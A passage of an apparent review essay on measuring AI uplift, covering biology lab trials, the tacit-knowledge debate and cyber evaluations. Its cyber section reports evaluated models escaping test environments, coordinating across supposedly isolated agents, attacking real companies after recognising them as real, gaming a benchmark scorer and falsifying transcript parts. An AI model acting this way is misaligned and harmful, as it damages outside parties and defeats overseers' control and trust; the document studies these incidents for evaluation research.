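The 29 were probably also better than average at the work. People who choose carefully on a computer may well be careful at the bench, and in the trial's cell culture task, participants who scored higher on a test of non-verbal reasoning were more likely to succeed. The re-coding adds a further bias because it uses the last attempt. Someone who began with the right pieces, failed through clumsy technique, concluded that the pieces were wrong and switched would be counted as having chosen badly. Someone who spent weeks on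 the wrong pieces and switched near the end would be counted as having chosen well, even though they might have failed because the late switch left too little time to practise. Even without these biases, the sample of 29 is so small that the 95% confidence interval would run from about 26% to 59%.

By a rough calculation, better advice could have let about 25 of the 77 people in the AI group (32%) finish the cloning task, compared with 18% of the control group. The trial would probably have found that difference significant. The calculation assumes that all 60 people would have used the right pieces and method, and that the 31 who had not done so would then have succeeded as often as the 29 who had. If the 31 had succeeded only half as often as the 29, the figure would have been about 24%.

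The effect on the trial's main outcome would have been smaller. Four of the 12 people who finished the cloning task also completed the other two core tasks. If 25 people had finished cloning and the same third had completed the other two, the AI group would have had about eight successes instead of four, still short of the 13 it needed for a significant result. The reanalysis therefore gives good reason to think that the trial understates the effect of a model with correct advice, but not that correct advice on this one step would have made most novices competent.

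### Bad advice, bad questions and newer models

Rodriguez and colleagues also looked at how 2026 models handle the same problem, and report that these models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes that models made in mid-2025. A 2026 model recommended the right pieces and method where a 2025 model had recommended the wrong ones. The newer models also handled poor prompts much better. They conclude that a new trial could find more uplift.

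Bad advice in a transcript may be partly the result of a bad question. A model that answers poorly written questions well, or prompts users for missing details, may help novices more than its gains on expert-written benchmarks suggest.

Still, asking a new model an old question is a benchmark test, and people often do worse than the models they use, as in the study by Scale AI and SecureBio. It is reasonable to expect more uplift at the cloning step from a 2026 model, but measuring how much more would require another trial.

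The control group had no AI advice, and only 14 of its 76 members finished the cloning task. Bad advice can therefore explain why the models failed to help, but not why novices found cloning so hard. Transcripts exist only for the people who talked to a model, so evidence about the control group's difficulties would have to come from notebooks and search histories.

On construct validity, the reanalysis makes benchmarks of written advice look more relevant than the trial's original coding did. If many participants failed because they started with the wrong materials, the quality of written advice limited their success, as did hands-on skill. The trial's transcripts also fit this reading, since participants got usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture, the core task on which AI seemed to help most.

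*BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) tests the planning of cloning experiments directly, using a simulator that stops at the first error that would block the experiment. Like the reanalysis, it therefore can't show whether step five of a plan would have worked if the plan fails at step two. *BenchBench-Cloning* also acknowledges that it doesn't measure whether a model improves results in the lab.

### The dispute over tacit knowledge

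The reanalysis belongs to an older argument about tacit knowledge, the know-how that people find hard to write down or teach. A week before it appeared, SecureBio published a general case against relying on this barrier. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, wrote with four colleagues and drew on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience. (Mak is also an author of the reanalysis, so the two pieces aren't independent.)

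They start from an existing division into three kinds. Weak tacit knowledge is expert judgement that somebody could write down but usually hasn't. Somatic tacit knowledge is physical skill. Communal tacit knowledge is spread across a group whose members know different things. Jia and colleagues think it matters more how long each skill takes to acquire and whether a dangerous outcome requires it. They give these estimates:

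| Skill | Time to acquire |
|---|---|
| Manual techniques, such as measuring liquids | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

Jia and colleagues accept that the skills at the bottom of the table are real barriers for novices, but argue that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only the skills at the top. Those skills are well documented, many of the procedures tolerate a fair amount of error, and huge numbers of people learn them. American institutions awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and some 7,500 students a year enter iGEM, a synthetic biology competition.

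These numbers show that ordinary people can learn laboratory work, but most of them learned it with teachers, teammates and an equipped laboratory. The Active Site trial is better evidence because its participants had no teacher. Over half of the control group kept human cells alive through three generations, after at most 156 hours in the laboratory spread over five tasks. Sterile technique and judging cells by eye are standard examples of tacit knowledge, so this result supports Jia and colleagues. The virus production result supports them less. Fewer than one in five of the AI group succeeded at that task, and a wrong choice in the cloning task couldn't have caused the failures because participants received ready-made DNA.

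The most developed case on the other side comes from the history of weapons programmes. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a scholar of biological weapons, argued in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) that states and groups with money, scientists and written procedures have repeatedly struggled to make these weapons work. She drew partly on interviews with people who had worked in the Soviet and American programmes. In her account, the decisive knowledge belonged to teams that had worked together for years, and it was hard to pass on in writing. A new Soviet plant that received documents from an older one still needed experienced staff and years of adjustment. Secrecy made this harder by keeping specialists from talking to each other. Aum Shinrikyo's biological attacks failed even though the group had trained scientists and ample funds.

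This is strong evidence against the idea that instructions alone are enough. It bears less directly on Jia and colleagues' claim, because the state programmes wanted large quantities of reliable weapons, while they have in mind the least demanding route to serious harm. The main dispute is whether that route is as simple as they say, and nobody can settle it in public. The history also predates AI models that answer follow-up questions. Visiting specialists helped new plants partly by advising them on why something had failed, and current models can offer some of that advice. Some of Aum's failures were also due to bad choices. The anthrax it sprayed in Tokyo was a harmless vaccine strain, so more manual skill would not have made that attack work.

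Both sides agree that expert judgement is the hard part, so a model's ability to interpret failed experiments matters more to the dispute than its ability to explain a standard technique. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 2026) introduces a benchmark of 100 routine tasks that use raw experimental data. OpenAI built it because real laboratory work is full of ambiguous images and conflicting observations, which benchmarks based on published figures may miss.

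Machines can do some of the manual work. In the robot experiments by Liu and colleagues, the model's most common mistakes were misnaming equipment and giving the robot's gripper wrong commands, and it consistently fixed them after seeing one error message. Novices who misuse a machine by hand get no such message.

### Ten people at Los Alamos

An earlier, much smaller experiment ran into the equipment problem. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to get bacteria to take up a supplied piece of DNA and produce a harmless protein. All ten could use the internet, and five could also use OpenAI's o1 model. The work took three days, and each person had two attempts.

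| Outcome | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three days at the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Completed all three days within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Laboratory analysis confirmed the protein | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The AI group led on every measure, but with five people per group this is very weak evidence that AI helped. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a first-attempt lead at least this large about a quarter of the time. Specialists also helped participants who got stuck, so the figures don't show what either group could have done without that help. Romero-Severson and colleagues say only that the results are consistent with uplift.

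In preparatory sessions, researchers saw that a version of ChatGPT with voice and video repeatedly gave instructions to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. Volunteers also found the voice and video distracting and mostly used written instructions instead. The o1 model seemed to avoid inventing buttons, but its answers were so long that reading them slowed people down.

From this experience, Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that uplift studies should aim at description and give up on statistical power. They think a formal test of whether uplift occurred doesn't make sense, because people differ too much in aptitude, temperament and motivation, and success is too hard to measure. They would rather have a detailed record of each stage, including the number and kinds of mistakes people made, and give observations of behaviour as much weight as the numbers. They also recommend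 splitting the work into independent segments, so that someone who fails the first can still attempt the second. A detailed record could also help developers choose safeguards. If it showed that novices depend on a model to operate unfamiliar equipment, for example, a developer might restrict that kind of help.

The reanalysis of the Active Site trial shows the value of this approach. The notebooks showed whether failures came from poor technique or wrong materials, which the trial's statistics could not. Dividing the trial into segments would have helped even more, because every participant would have started the lab work with the right materials, whatever they had chosen on the computer.

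But description alone can't show what AI contributed. In the Los Alamos pilot, the AI group did slightly better, although observers saw a model confuse people by referring to buttons that didn't exist. Those observations alone might suggest that AI was a hindrance. The Active Site transcripts show many people making progress with a model's help, but they don't show that a similar number succeeded without it. Variation between people makes random assignment more useful, because it spreads the differences over both groups. It is also a reason to recruit more people.

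Romero-Severson and colleagues say that regulators don't currently need a single yes-or-no answer from these studies. But developers often do. Anthropic, for example, compared its planning trial with a numerical limit of 2.8, which can't be done with descriptive observations alone. Descriptive studies also still need large samples. As a rule of thumb, Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest at least 100 people with AI access for a study meant to observe successes that occur 1% of the time. Even 100 people would give only a 63% chance of seeing at least one such success.

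A trial could provide both kinds of evidence if it randomised the suspected cause of failure as well as access to the model. For the cloning task, researchers could give some participants in the AI group the right materials and method, and leave the others to work them out with the model. If hands-on skill is the main barrier, about a fifth of each group should succeed, whereas participants given the right materials should do up to twice as well if the main barrier is wrong choices. With a one-sided test like Active Site's, researchers would need roughly 60 people at the bench in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling. About that many people requested materials in the original AI group.

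## Cyber evaluations and break-ins at real companies

Predictions about dangerous capabilities are much easier to check in cybersecurity than in biology. Musheno points out that whole cyber operations take place online, so a model can attempt every step itself. He also notes that AI training favours skills such as coding, whose results are easy to validate. An intruder either gets into a system or doesn't, and usually leaves records. Owners can also lawfully invite people to attack their real systems, whereas nobody could authorise a real biological attack.

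In 2026, models that developers were evaluating broke into the systems of outside organisations. These incidents let researchers compare test scores with real outcomes, although nobody designed them for that purpose.

### Flags, exploits and simulated networks

In a capture-the-flag task, a model must find and exploit a weakness in a small target system to retrieve hidden data, the flag. Anthropic began its cyber evaluations in February 2025 with Cybench, a set of 40 such tasks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has a larger suite with four difficulty levels. Before April 2025, no model could complete its expert-level tasks. A year later, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives slightly later figures of 71.4% for GPT-5.5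 and 68.6% for Mythos Preview. It is unclear which model was better, because the 2.8-point gap between them is smaller than the 4.4-point gap between Mythos Preview's own two scores.

AISI also estimates time horizons, meaning the length of task, in human experts' time, that a model completes 80% of the time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon at 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that horizons were doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months. Even at the faster rate, going from 16 minutes to eight hours would take

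$$4.7 \times \log_2\frac{480}{16} \approx 23 \text{ months}$$

By May 2026, about eight months after Sonnet 4.5's release, Mythos Preview was solving all six of AISI's tasks longer than eight hours on every attempt. Sonnet 4.5 was somewhat behind the best cyber models of its time, so comparing the two slightly overstates the progress. AISI had limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the units of text that a model processes. Without that limit, the best models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon for them.

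Other benchmarks use vulnerabilities in real software. In ExploitGym, which has 898 tasks, the evaluator names a vulnerability and the model has to exploit it to obtain a flag. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that before July 2026 the company's models had never solved 198 of these tasks. Some tasks are impossible because the named vulnerability can't be exploited in the way the task requires. The highest score a model could get without cheating is therefore somewhere between 78% and 100%.

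Cyber ranges are simulated networks in which a model has to chain many steps. AISI's "The Last Ones" is a 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. NIST, the American standards agency, has also used it to compare the leading American models with Chinese models whose weights anyone can download. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens.

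| Model | Average steps completed (of 32) | Full completions in 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, as tested in April 2026 | 22 | 3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | – | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 3 |
| GLM-5.2 (open weights) | 11 | – |
| Kimi K3 (open weights) | 17 | 1 |
| Leading American models in NIST's comparison | 28.5 | – |

Six successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%. But the overall trend is clear, since no model had finished this range before Mythos Preview, and within months the best models were averaging close to the maximum.

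A second AISI range, "Cooling Tower", simulates an industrial control system. Mythos Preview failed it in April because it got stuck in the office-computer sections, so the failure was no evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment. A month later, the newer checkpoint with the same name completed the range in three of ten attempts, so using the April result to rule out this capability would have been a mistake within weeks.

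Both ranges are easier than many real networks. They have no active defenders and lack common defensive tools, and models are not penalized for setting off alarms. Models also start with access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to gain. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems by itself. AISI is now building ranges with active defences, partly because undefended ones will soon be too easy to show differences between the best models.

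### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been running ExploitGym on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal research model, without the safeguards it applies to released products. The test environment had no direct connection to the internet, but the models got online by exploiting a previously unknown vulnerability. Over the following days they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and begun to contain it before OpenAI got in touch.

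Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examined the records at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes about 1,200 agents, each a separate run of a model, that were supposed to work in isolation. The agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

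OpenAI later attributed the incident to the models' training as well as to poor containment. Training had reinforced increasingly complex forms of cheating, and the agents rarely gave up on tasks that seemed impossible. They also adopted goals from one another. OpenAI hadn't applied its usual monitoring to these evaluations. It says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

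### Four incidents at Anthropic, and one evaluator's mistake

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported three break-ins, and the company disclosed a fourth in September. All four happened during capture-the-flag tasks built by Irregular, an outside evaluation company. The prompts told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

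- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. Over four runs, it got access to a database with several hundred rows of real data. It recognised that the company was real but carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository. Fifteen real systems ran it within about an hour, and the model used what it obtained from one of them to get into a security company's database.
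- An internal research model broke into one company's application after looking through about 9,000 possible targets. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems in January 2026, after it had been unable to abort its task.

In July Anthropic described the first three cases as closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, because the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. In September it revised this view, saying it had relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It now attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify continuing, and to recklessness. When researchers re-ran Mythos 5 from points within its transcript and added clearer signs that the target was real, the model usually still attacked,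 and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

Meta and Google confirmed similar cases. Meta blamed a misconfiguration in Irregular's testing for letting a Meta model get online and exploit a vulnerability in another company's service (ABC News, *Meta says its AI model hacked another company*, 2026). Google confirmed on 18 September that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the fictional target again had the same name as a real company, and that the model stopped once it detected that it had reached real businesses. Irregular said the cause was the same security issues that had affected other developers' models. OpenAI (2026) reported that its models also broke into a real website during Irregular's tests.

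Models from four developers broke into real systems through one evaluator's faulty set-up. The incidents show that the ability is common among leading models, but they are not four independent estimates of how often such break-ins would happen elsewhere.

### How cheating corrupted the ExploitGym score

OpenAI at first reported that its models had obtained test solutions from Hugging Face's database. METR's investigation suggests that the models broke in mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Within hours, they had found a general way to work out the flags without doing the tasks. But they expected the scorer to check their transcripts and reject any flag obtained improperly. OpenAI's version of the test did not check transcripts this way, so the attack on Hugging Face could not have improved the models' scores.

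Because of the cheating, a correct flag was no longer evidence that an agent had exploited the named vulnerability. If agents had submitted flags they had worked out for all 198 previously unsolved tasks, the benchmark score could have risen by 22 percentage points without any gain in the skill that ExploitGym is meant to measure.

The agents also shared what they found, so their results were not independent. If one agent discovers a cheat and a hundred others copy it, the evaluator records a hundred successes that all come from one discovery. Evaluators can check the results by reading the transcripts, although METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it examined.

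The score could also greatly understate what the models could do. An agent that failed an impossible task but helped break into a real company would get no marks. An evaluation that checks only the final flag could therefore overestimate skill at exploiting a named vulnerability and underestimate the more dangerous ability to find a route through several systems, without detecting either error.

### What the break-ins prove

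The incidents show that the models' cyber abilities work on some real targets. OpenAI argues from the Hugging Face case that the abilities AISI had measured in simulated networks also apply in real-world settings. That is a reasonable conclusion about what is possible, because Hugging Face was a working company with its own security team, and the models found previously unknown vulnerabilities in its systems without access to the source code.

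How often such attacks would succeed is still unknown. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 runs and found six in which Claude broke into a real system, about one in 23,500. The search included every run in which Claude could have reached the internet, whether or not it tried to attack anything there, so this figure is not a success rate. The count may also have been too low, because the search missed the set of transcripts containing the fourth incident. A later scan of about 481 million transcripts found no further cases as serious. Records of an attack are useful only if somebody looks at them, and neither of the two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had noticed the intrusion.

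AISI's *Incident Report* gives a more useful denominator of 122 cyber range runs, across seven models, in which AISI had deliberately allowed internet access. In ten of those runs, agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet, including an attempt to get malicious code into a public software project. This happened in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21%) and one of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures measure how often the models tried something they shouldn't have. The runs were not fully independent, because some agents reused accounts that earlier ones had left behind.

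None of the serious attempts in AISI's test succeeded, partly because a human maintainer refused to approve the code. McKerchar's *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, from the security company Sophos, makes a similar point about the other incidents, arguing that ordinary security practices still decide the outcome. The incidents at Anthropic support this view, since the models used basic methods against weak defences. Hugging Face is a partial counterexample, because its defenders detected the attack only after the models had got deep into its systems. AISI also warns that in several of its own cases the attempts nearly succeeded.

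The Hugging Face attack also happened under unusual conditions. It used hundreds of agents and an enormous amount of computation, and OpenAI had left out the protections that its customers' models run with. In a later test, adding the standard ChatGPT instructions and software reduced the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than 100-fold. That is reassuring about accidents in ordinary use, but less so about deliberate misuse, because people can run open-weight models without a developer's protections. AISI found that the open-weight GLM-5.2 got as far in "The Last Ones" as Claude Opus 4.5, which had come out less than seven months earlier.

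None of these incidents involved a human attacker, so they do not measure uplift. A criminal might direct a model more effectively than it directed itself, or might already be able to break into the same weak systems without a model.

### Software flaws, criminal use and human uplift

Models have also found flaws in real software when people asked them to. Musheno cites the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, in which automated systems found 18 previously unknown vulnerabilities in real software and produced 11 patches. AISI spent two weeks using several leading models to look for configuration errors in a staging version of its own research platform, and fixed several real ones.

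These results are good evidence that the skill transfers from exercises to real code. The counts are hard to interpret as measures of danger, because they do not show how many flaws the systems missed or how many a skilled attacker could have used. Finding a flaw is only one step in an attack, and the software's owner can use the same finding to fix the flaw.

Developers have reported criminal and state-backed use as well. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude against roughly 30 organisations and got into a handful of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, with people making the main decisions. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes claimed to have obtained credentials that didn't work.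 *Alphabet's Google disrupts AI hackers exploiting unknown digital flaw* (O'Brien, May 2026) reports that Google disrupted another group.

The espionage case is closer than the testing incidents to the outcome that dangerous capability evaluations are about, because people intended the harm and chose the targets. It also provides an approximate success rate, but it has no control group. Well-funded attackers might have entered the same organisations without Claude, perhaps more slowly or with more staff. Anthropic also knows only about the misuse of its own models that it detects.

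Meta published a controlled study of human uplift in 2024 as part of its CyberSecEval 3 benchmark. Sixty-two Meta employees, half of them specialists in offensive security, attempted one hacking challenge with the internet alone and another with the internet and Llama 3 405B. Meta found no significant improvement with the model. Practice on the first challenge should have helped participants on the second, when they all used the model, so the order probably didn't hide a benefit. But the result is weak evidence about today's models because, according to AISI, the best models of that time could barely complete beginner-level cyber tasks.

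Controlled human studies may also matter less in cybersecurity than in biology for attacks that a model can run from start to finish. Novices in the study by Scale AI and SecureBio often did worse than the models they used, but in these attacks the user has fewer chances to worsen the result. The attacker would still have to get access to a suitable model and profit from the break-in, and cyber ranges don't test either.

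### Whether earlier scores had predicted the break-ins

AISI's tests gave a good warning that models could attack weakly defended systems. Most of the break-ins during Irregular's tests involved roughly this kind of target. AISI published its conclusion about Mythos Preview in April 2026, three months before the first disclosures of the break-ins.

A developer would still have been wrong to rule out dangerous capabilities because a model failed to finish a range. Claude Opus 4.6 completed only half the steps of "The Last Ones" on average and never finished it, yet an early version had already broken into real systems in January. Taking over a whole simulated network can be harder than entering one badly protected real system. Because the ranges have no defenders, they are too easy to test attacks on well-protected companies. They also have so many steps that a model can fail to finish one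 and still be able to do damage.

Scores from autonomous tests can also underestimate what a model contributes when people direct it. The espionage campaign took place in September 2025. Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that month, and AISI later estimated its time horizon at 16 minutes. Operators who plan an attack and check the results don't need a model that can work reliably for hours, so a short time horizon is poor evidence that a model would be of little use to an experienced group.

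The tests predicted the Hugging Face attack less well. AISI had warned in May that its results did not show how models would perform against defended real-world systems. Its range results also came from separate attempts, whereas the agents that attacked Hugging Face shared their discoveries and did things none of them could have done alone. An accurate score for one agent may therefore underestimate what hundreds can do together.

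It also wasn't possible to predict from capability scores that models would attack outsiders without being asked, because that depends on a model's behaviour as well as its ability. Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release behaviour checks did not reveal misalignment this severe. It had never tested a cyber task that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and couldn't be solved within the permitted systems. In a later reconstruction of such a task, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such an action only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what the lower figure means for real systems.

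AISI plans to track how AI performs in penetration tests, in which organisations invite people to attack their real systems. With enough of these tests, researchers could compare models with different benchmark scores on the same defended networks. They could also compare human teams with and without a model. Recording failed attempts would give the success rates that are missing for the 2026 incidents, and researchers could also record how quickly the defenders noticed each attack.

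## Correlates of uplift: benchmarks as substitutes for trials

Penetration tests may eventually show whether cyber scores predict success against real defenders. Biology has no lawful equivalent, and the closest substitute, a trial in a working laboratory, takes too long to repeat for every new model. SecureBio proposes finding out which benchmark results rise and fall with the results of human trials, then relying on those benchmarks, which it calls correlates of uplift, between trials.

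### Four tiers of evidence

The proposal is part of a ranking of evidence on AI and biological risk. SecureBio puts the least convincing kind first:

1. Theoretical arguments, including expert interviews, forecasts and lessons from past weapons programmes. These attracted the field's first researchers and funders, but they rarely persuade a sceptic.
2. Evaluations of a model on a computer, from multiple-choice exams to long agentic tasks.
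3. Uplift studies in the real world.
4. Actual incidents and near misses.

SecureBio gives demonstrations, such as a single alarming transcript, no tier of their own and regards them mainly as a way of presenting evidence from the other tiers. Expert opinion belongs in the first tier however many experts agree, because a survey of experts measures what they believe. One such survey, cited in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026), covered more than 100 national security specialists and found that 70% thought AI meaningfully raises the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or will within three years.

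Each step up the ranking costs more and takes longer. SecureBio thinks researchers might manage a good uplift study once a year. Once a benchmark exists, evaluators can rerun it cheaply, and they can run it before a model's release.

If a stronger model comes out soon after a trial ends, researchers who kept detailed records can look for benchmark tasks that match the points where participants got stuck or where AI help got them past a problem. A newer model that does better on those tasks probably gives more uplift. Rodriguez and colleagues did something like this for the cloning task in the Active Site trial, but they could not check whether the difference in scores matched the difference in uplift, because that requires a second trial.

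Two of the drawbacks SecureBio lists for benchmarks would make it harder to check whether benchmark scores predict uplift in trials. Benchmarks usually saturate within a few model generations, so one may go out of use before there are enough trials to validate it. The benchmarks closest to real harm may also have to stay private, so few outsiders could check them against trials.

### The case for measuring people

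Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, argue that uplift should be a core safety measure. Benchmarks measure what a model can produce, but harm depends on what a person can do with that output. Scores on safety benchmarks also tend to rise with general capability, so a change in score may reveal little about risk specifically. Red teamers, who try to provoke harmful answers, usually stop once they get one, and seldom check whether anyone could have used it or found the same information with a search engine.

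Vaccaro and colleagues want every study to include three conditions on the same tasks: people alone, the model alone, and people with the model. The main result would be the ratio of the performance of people with AI to that of people without it, as in Anthropic's planning trials. If nobody succeeds without AI and somebody succeeds with it, the ratio is infinite, which they would treat as a sign of a new capability that deserves the closest scrutiny.

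Small studies would often raise this flag by chance. If 3% of people succeed with or without AI, and each group has 30 people, about a quarter of studies would have no successes in the control group and at least one in the AI group.

Their statistical advice is better. They recommend that a study have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that matters for safety, and that researchers who want to claim safety show that the effect lies within limits set beforehand. Their example of the smallest effect that matters is a ratio of 5, which seems high. The Active Site trial makes a fivefold gain very unlikely, so it would count as reassuring by that standard, even though it could easily have missed a doubling of the odds of success.

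Vaccaro and colleagues accept that trials are too slow to repeat for every model, and their answer resembles SecureBio's. They would fit a regression to past trials,

$$U \approx \beta_1 B_1 + \beta_2 B_2 + \dots + \beta_n B_n$$

where $U$ is the uplift found with a model, the $B$s are its benchmark scores and the $\beta$s show how much each score contributes. Evaluators could then estimate a new model's uplift from its scores, and keep human trials for spot checks and for models whose estimate crosses a threshold. The remaining disagreement is mostly about what to do before anyone has fitted such a regression. SecureBio considers good benchmarks the best evidence readily available, whereas Vaccaro and colleagues want human studies to become as routine as benchmark scores.

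### What medicine learned about substitutes

When an outcome is slow or expensive to observe, medical researchers often measure a substitute, called a surrogate endpoint. In vaccine research, a correlate of protection is an immune measurement that predicts whether people will be protected. For influenza, an antibody level of 1:40 on a standard blood test is associated with roughly half the usual risk of infection, and regulators have accepted antibody results as grounds for approving new flu vaccines.

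The best-known failure of a substitute measure comes from heart medicine. In the 1980s, doctors knew that people who had frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die. Many prescribed drugs that suppressed the extra beats, believing this would save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) randomly assigned patients whose extra beats had responded to a drug to receive either the drug or a placebo. Over about ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the two main drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo. The drugs reduced extra beats, the substitute for survival, but more than doubled the death rate because they could also trigger fatal rhythms.

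In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out conditions that would rule out such cases. The treatment must affect the substitute and the true outcome, and the substitute must predict the true outcome. The last condition is the hardest to meet:

$$P(T \mid S, Z) = P(T \mid S)$$

Here $T$ is the true outcome, $S$ the substitute and $Z$ the treatment. Once a doctor knows the substitute's value, knowing which treatment the patient had should not change the prediction of $T$. The CAST drugs failed this condition because they affected survival in a way that did not involve the extra beats.

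CAST also shows why a correlation across patients isn't enough to justify a substitute. Patients with fewer extra beats lived longer on average, but partly because their hearts were less damaged. Researchers needed a correlation across trials, in which treatments that suppress more extra beats also prevent more deaths. In 2000 Marc Buyse, Geert Molenberghs and colleagues proposed measuring both correlations by pooling data from many trials.

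A 2021 comparison of seven COVID-19 vaccines found a rank correlation of about 0.8 between the antibody levels a vaccine produced and its efficacy. That is a small sample, but biologists also understood how antibodies stop the virus, and regulators later approved updated boosters largely on antibody results.

### Why one trial can't validate a benchmark

A benchmark gives one score per model, whereas doctors can measure antibodies in each patient. If everyone in a trial's AI group uses the same model, the score is the same for all of them, so the trial can't show any correlation between score and success. Researchers could correlate success with how well each participant answers written questions with the model's help, but that is a different test. To validate a benchmark, researchers need results from several models, tested on the same tasks with similar participants.

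One laboratory trial therefore gives at most one data point. The Active Site trial falls slightly short of one because its AI group used several models.

For AI, Prentice's last condition means in practice that two models with the same score should give users the same uplift. They might not if one gives clearer explanations, asks for missing details or refuses more often.

Validating a benchmark as a substitute for trials would require testing many models. If researchers tested five models and found a correlation of 0.8 between score and uplift, the 95% interval would run from about −0.3 to 0.99. Germany's institute for assessing medical treatments, IQWiG, accepts a substitute as valid only if the lower end of this interval is at least 0.85. Meeting that standard would take about 15 models even if the observed correlation were 0.95. At the $1.9 million that Active Site spent on its trial,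 15 trials would cost almost $30 million. A single trial with several AI groups, each using a different model, would be cheaper because the groups could share a control group.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest much lower thresholds for a related problem, whether a harmless task can substitute for a dangerous one. In one place they ask for an $R^2$ above 0.25, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.5, and in another for a correlation of only 0.25. At a correlation of 0.25, the harmless task would explain about 6% of the variation in uplift on the dangerous one.

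#### An invented example

Suppose researchers run a trial with two models. Model B scores twice as high as Model A on a benchmark of difficult troubleshooting questions. Participants succeed if they have the manual technique for the task and can find out why their first attempt failed. A quarter of them have the technique, regardless of which tools they use.

| | Internet only | Model A | Model B |
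|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | – | 30% | 60% |
| Have the technique | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Find the fault | 40% | 80% | 80% |
| Succeed | 10% | 20% | 20% |

The uplift is 10 percentage points with either model. Model B can answer harder questions, but beginners rarely get far enough to ask them, and Model A could already solve most of the problems they run into. An evaluator who had only Model A's result and assumed that uplift rises in proportion to the benchmark score would have predicted 20 points for Model B.

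A benchmark could also understate how much more useful a model has become in practice. SecureBio points out that coding agents became popular very suddenly once they were good enough for many real tasks. If a project has 20 steps and any single failure ruins it, raising the success rate per step from 90% to 97% raises the chance of finishing from 12% to 54%. A benchmark that tests single steps would show only the gain of 7 percentage points.

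#### Anthropic's planning trials as a first comparison

Anthropic has come closest to making this comparison in practice, by measuring uplift with several of its models on the same written tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues collected the ratios. In the planning trial, they were 1.5 with Claude Sonnet 3.7, 1.7 with Sonnet 4 and 2.5 with Opus 4. In a virus reconstruction task, they were 1.32 with Sonnet 3.7, 1.82 with Opus 4 and 1.97 with Opus 4.5. More capable models gave more uplift both times, as the idea of correlates predicts.

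But an earlier planning trial had found a ratio of 2.1 for Sonnet 3.7. The two results for Sonnet 3.7 differ by three times as much as the results for Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 within a single trial, so researchers can't safely combine ratios from trials with different participants or graders. These ratios are also based on grades given to documents. Neither the Active Site trial nor the Los Alamos pilot compared one model with another.

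### A test case from software development

Software is a good field for checking whether benchmarks predict uplift, because researchers can legally test the real task and models have many coding scores. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial run for METR with 16 developers. The developers listed 246 real tasks in large projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For almost every task, a virtual coin flip decided whether they could use AI, which mostly meant the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

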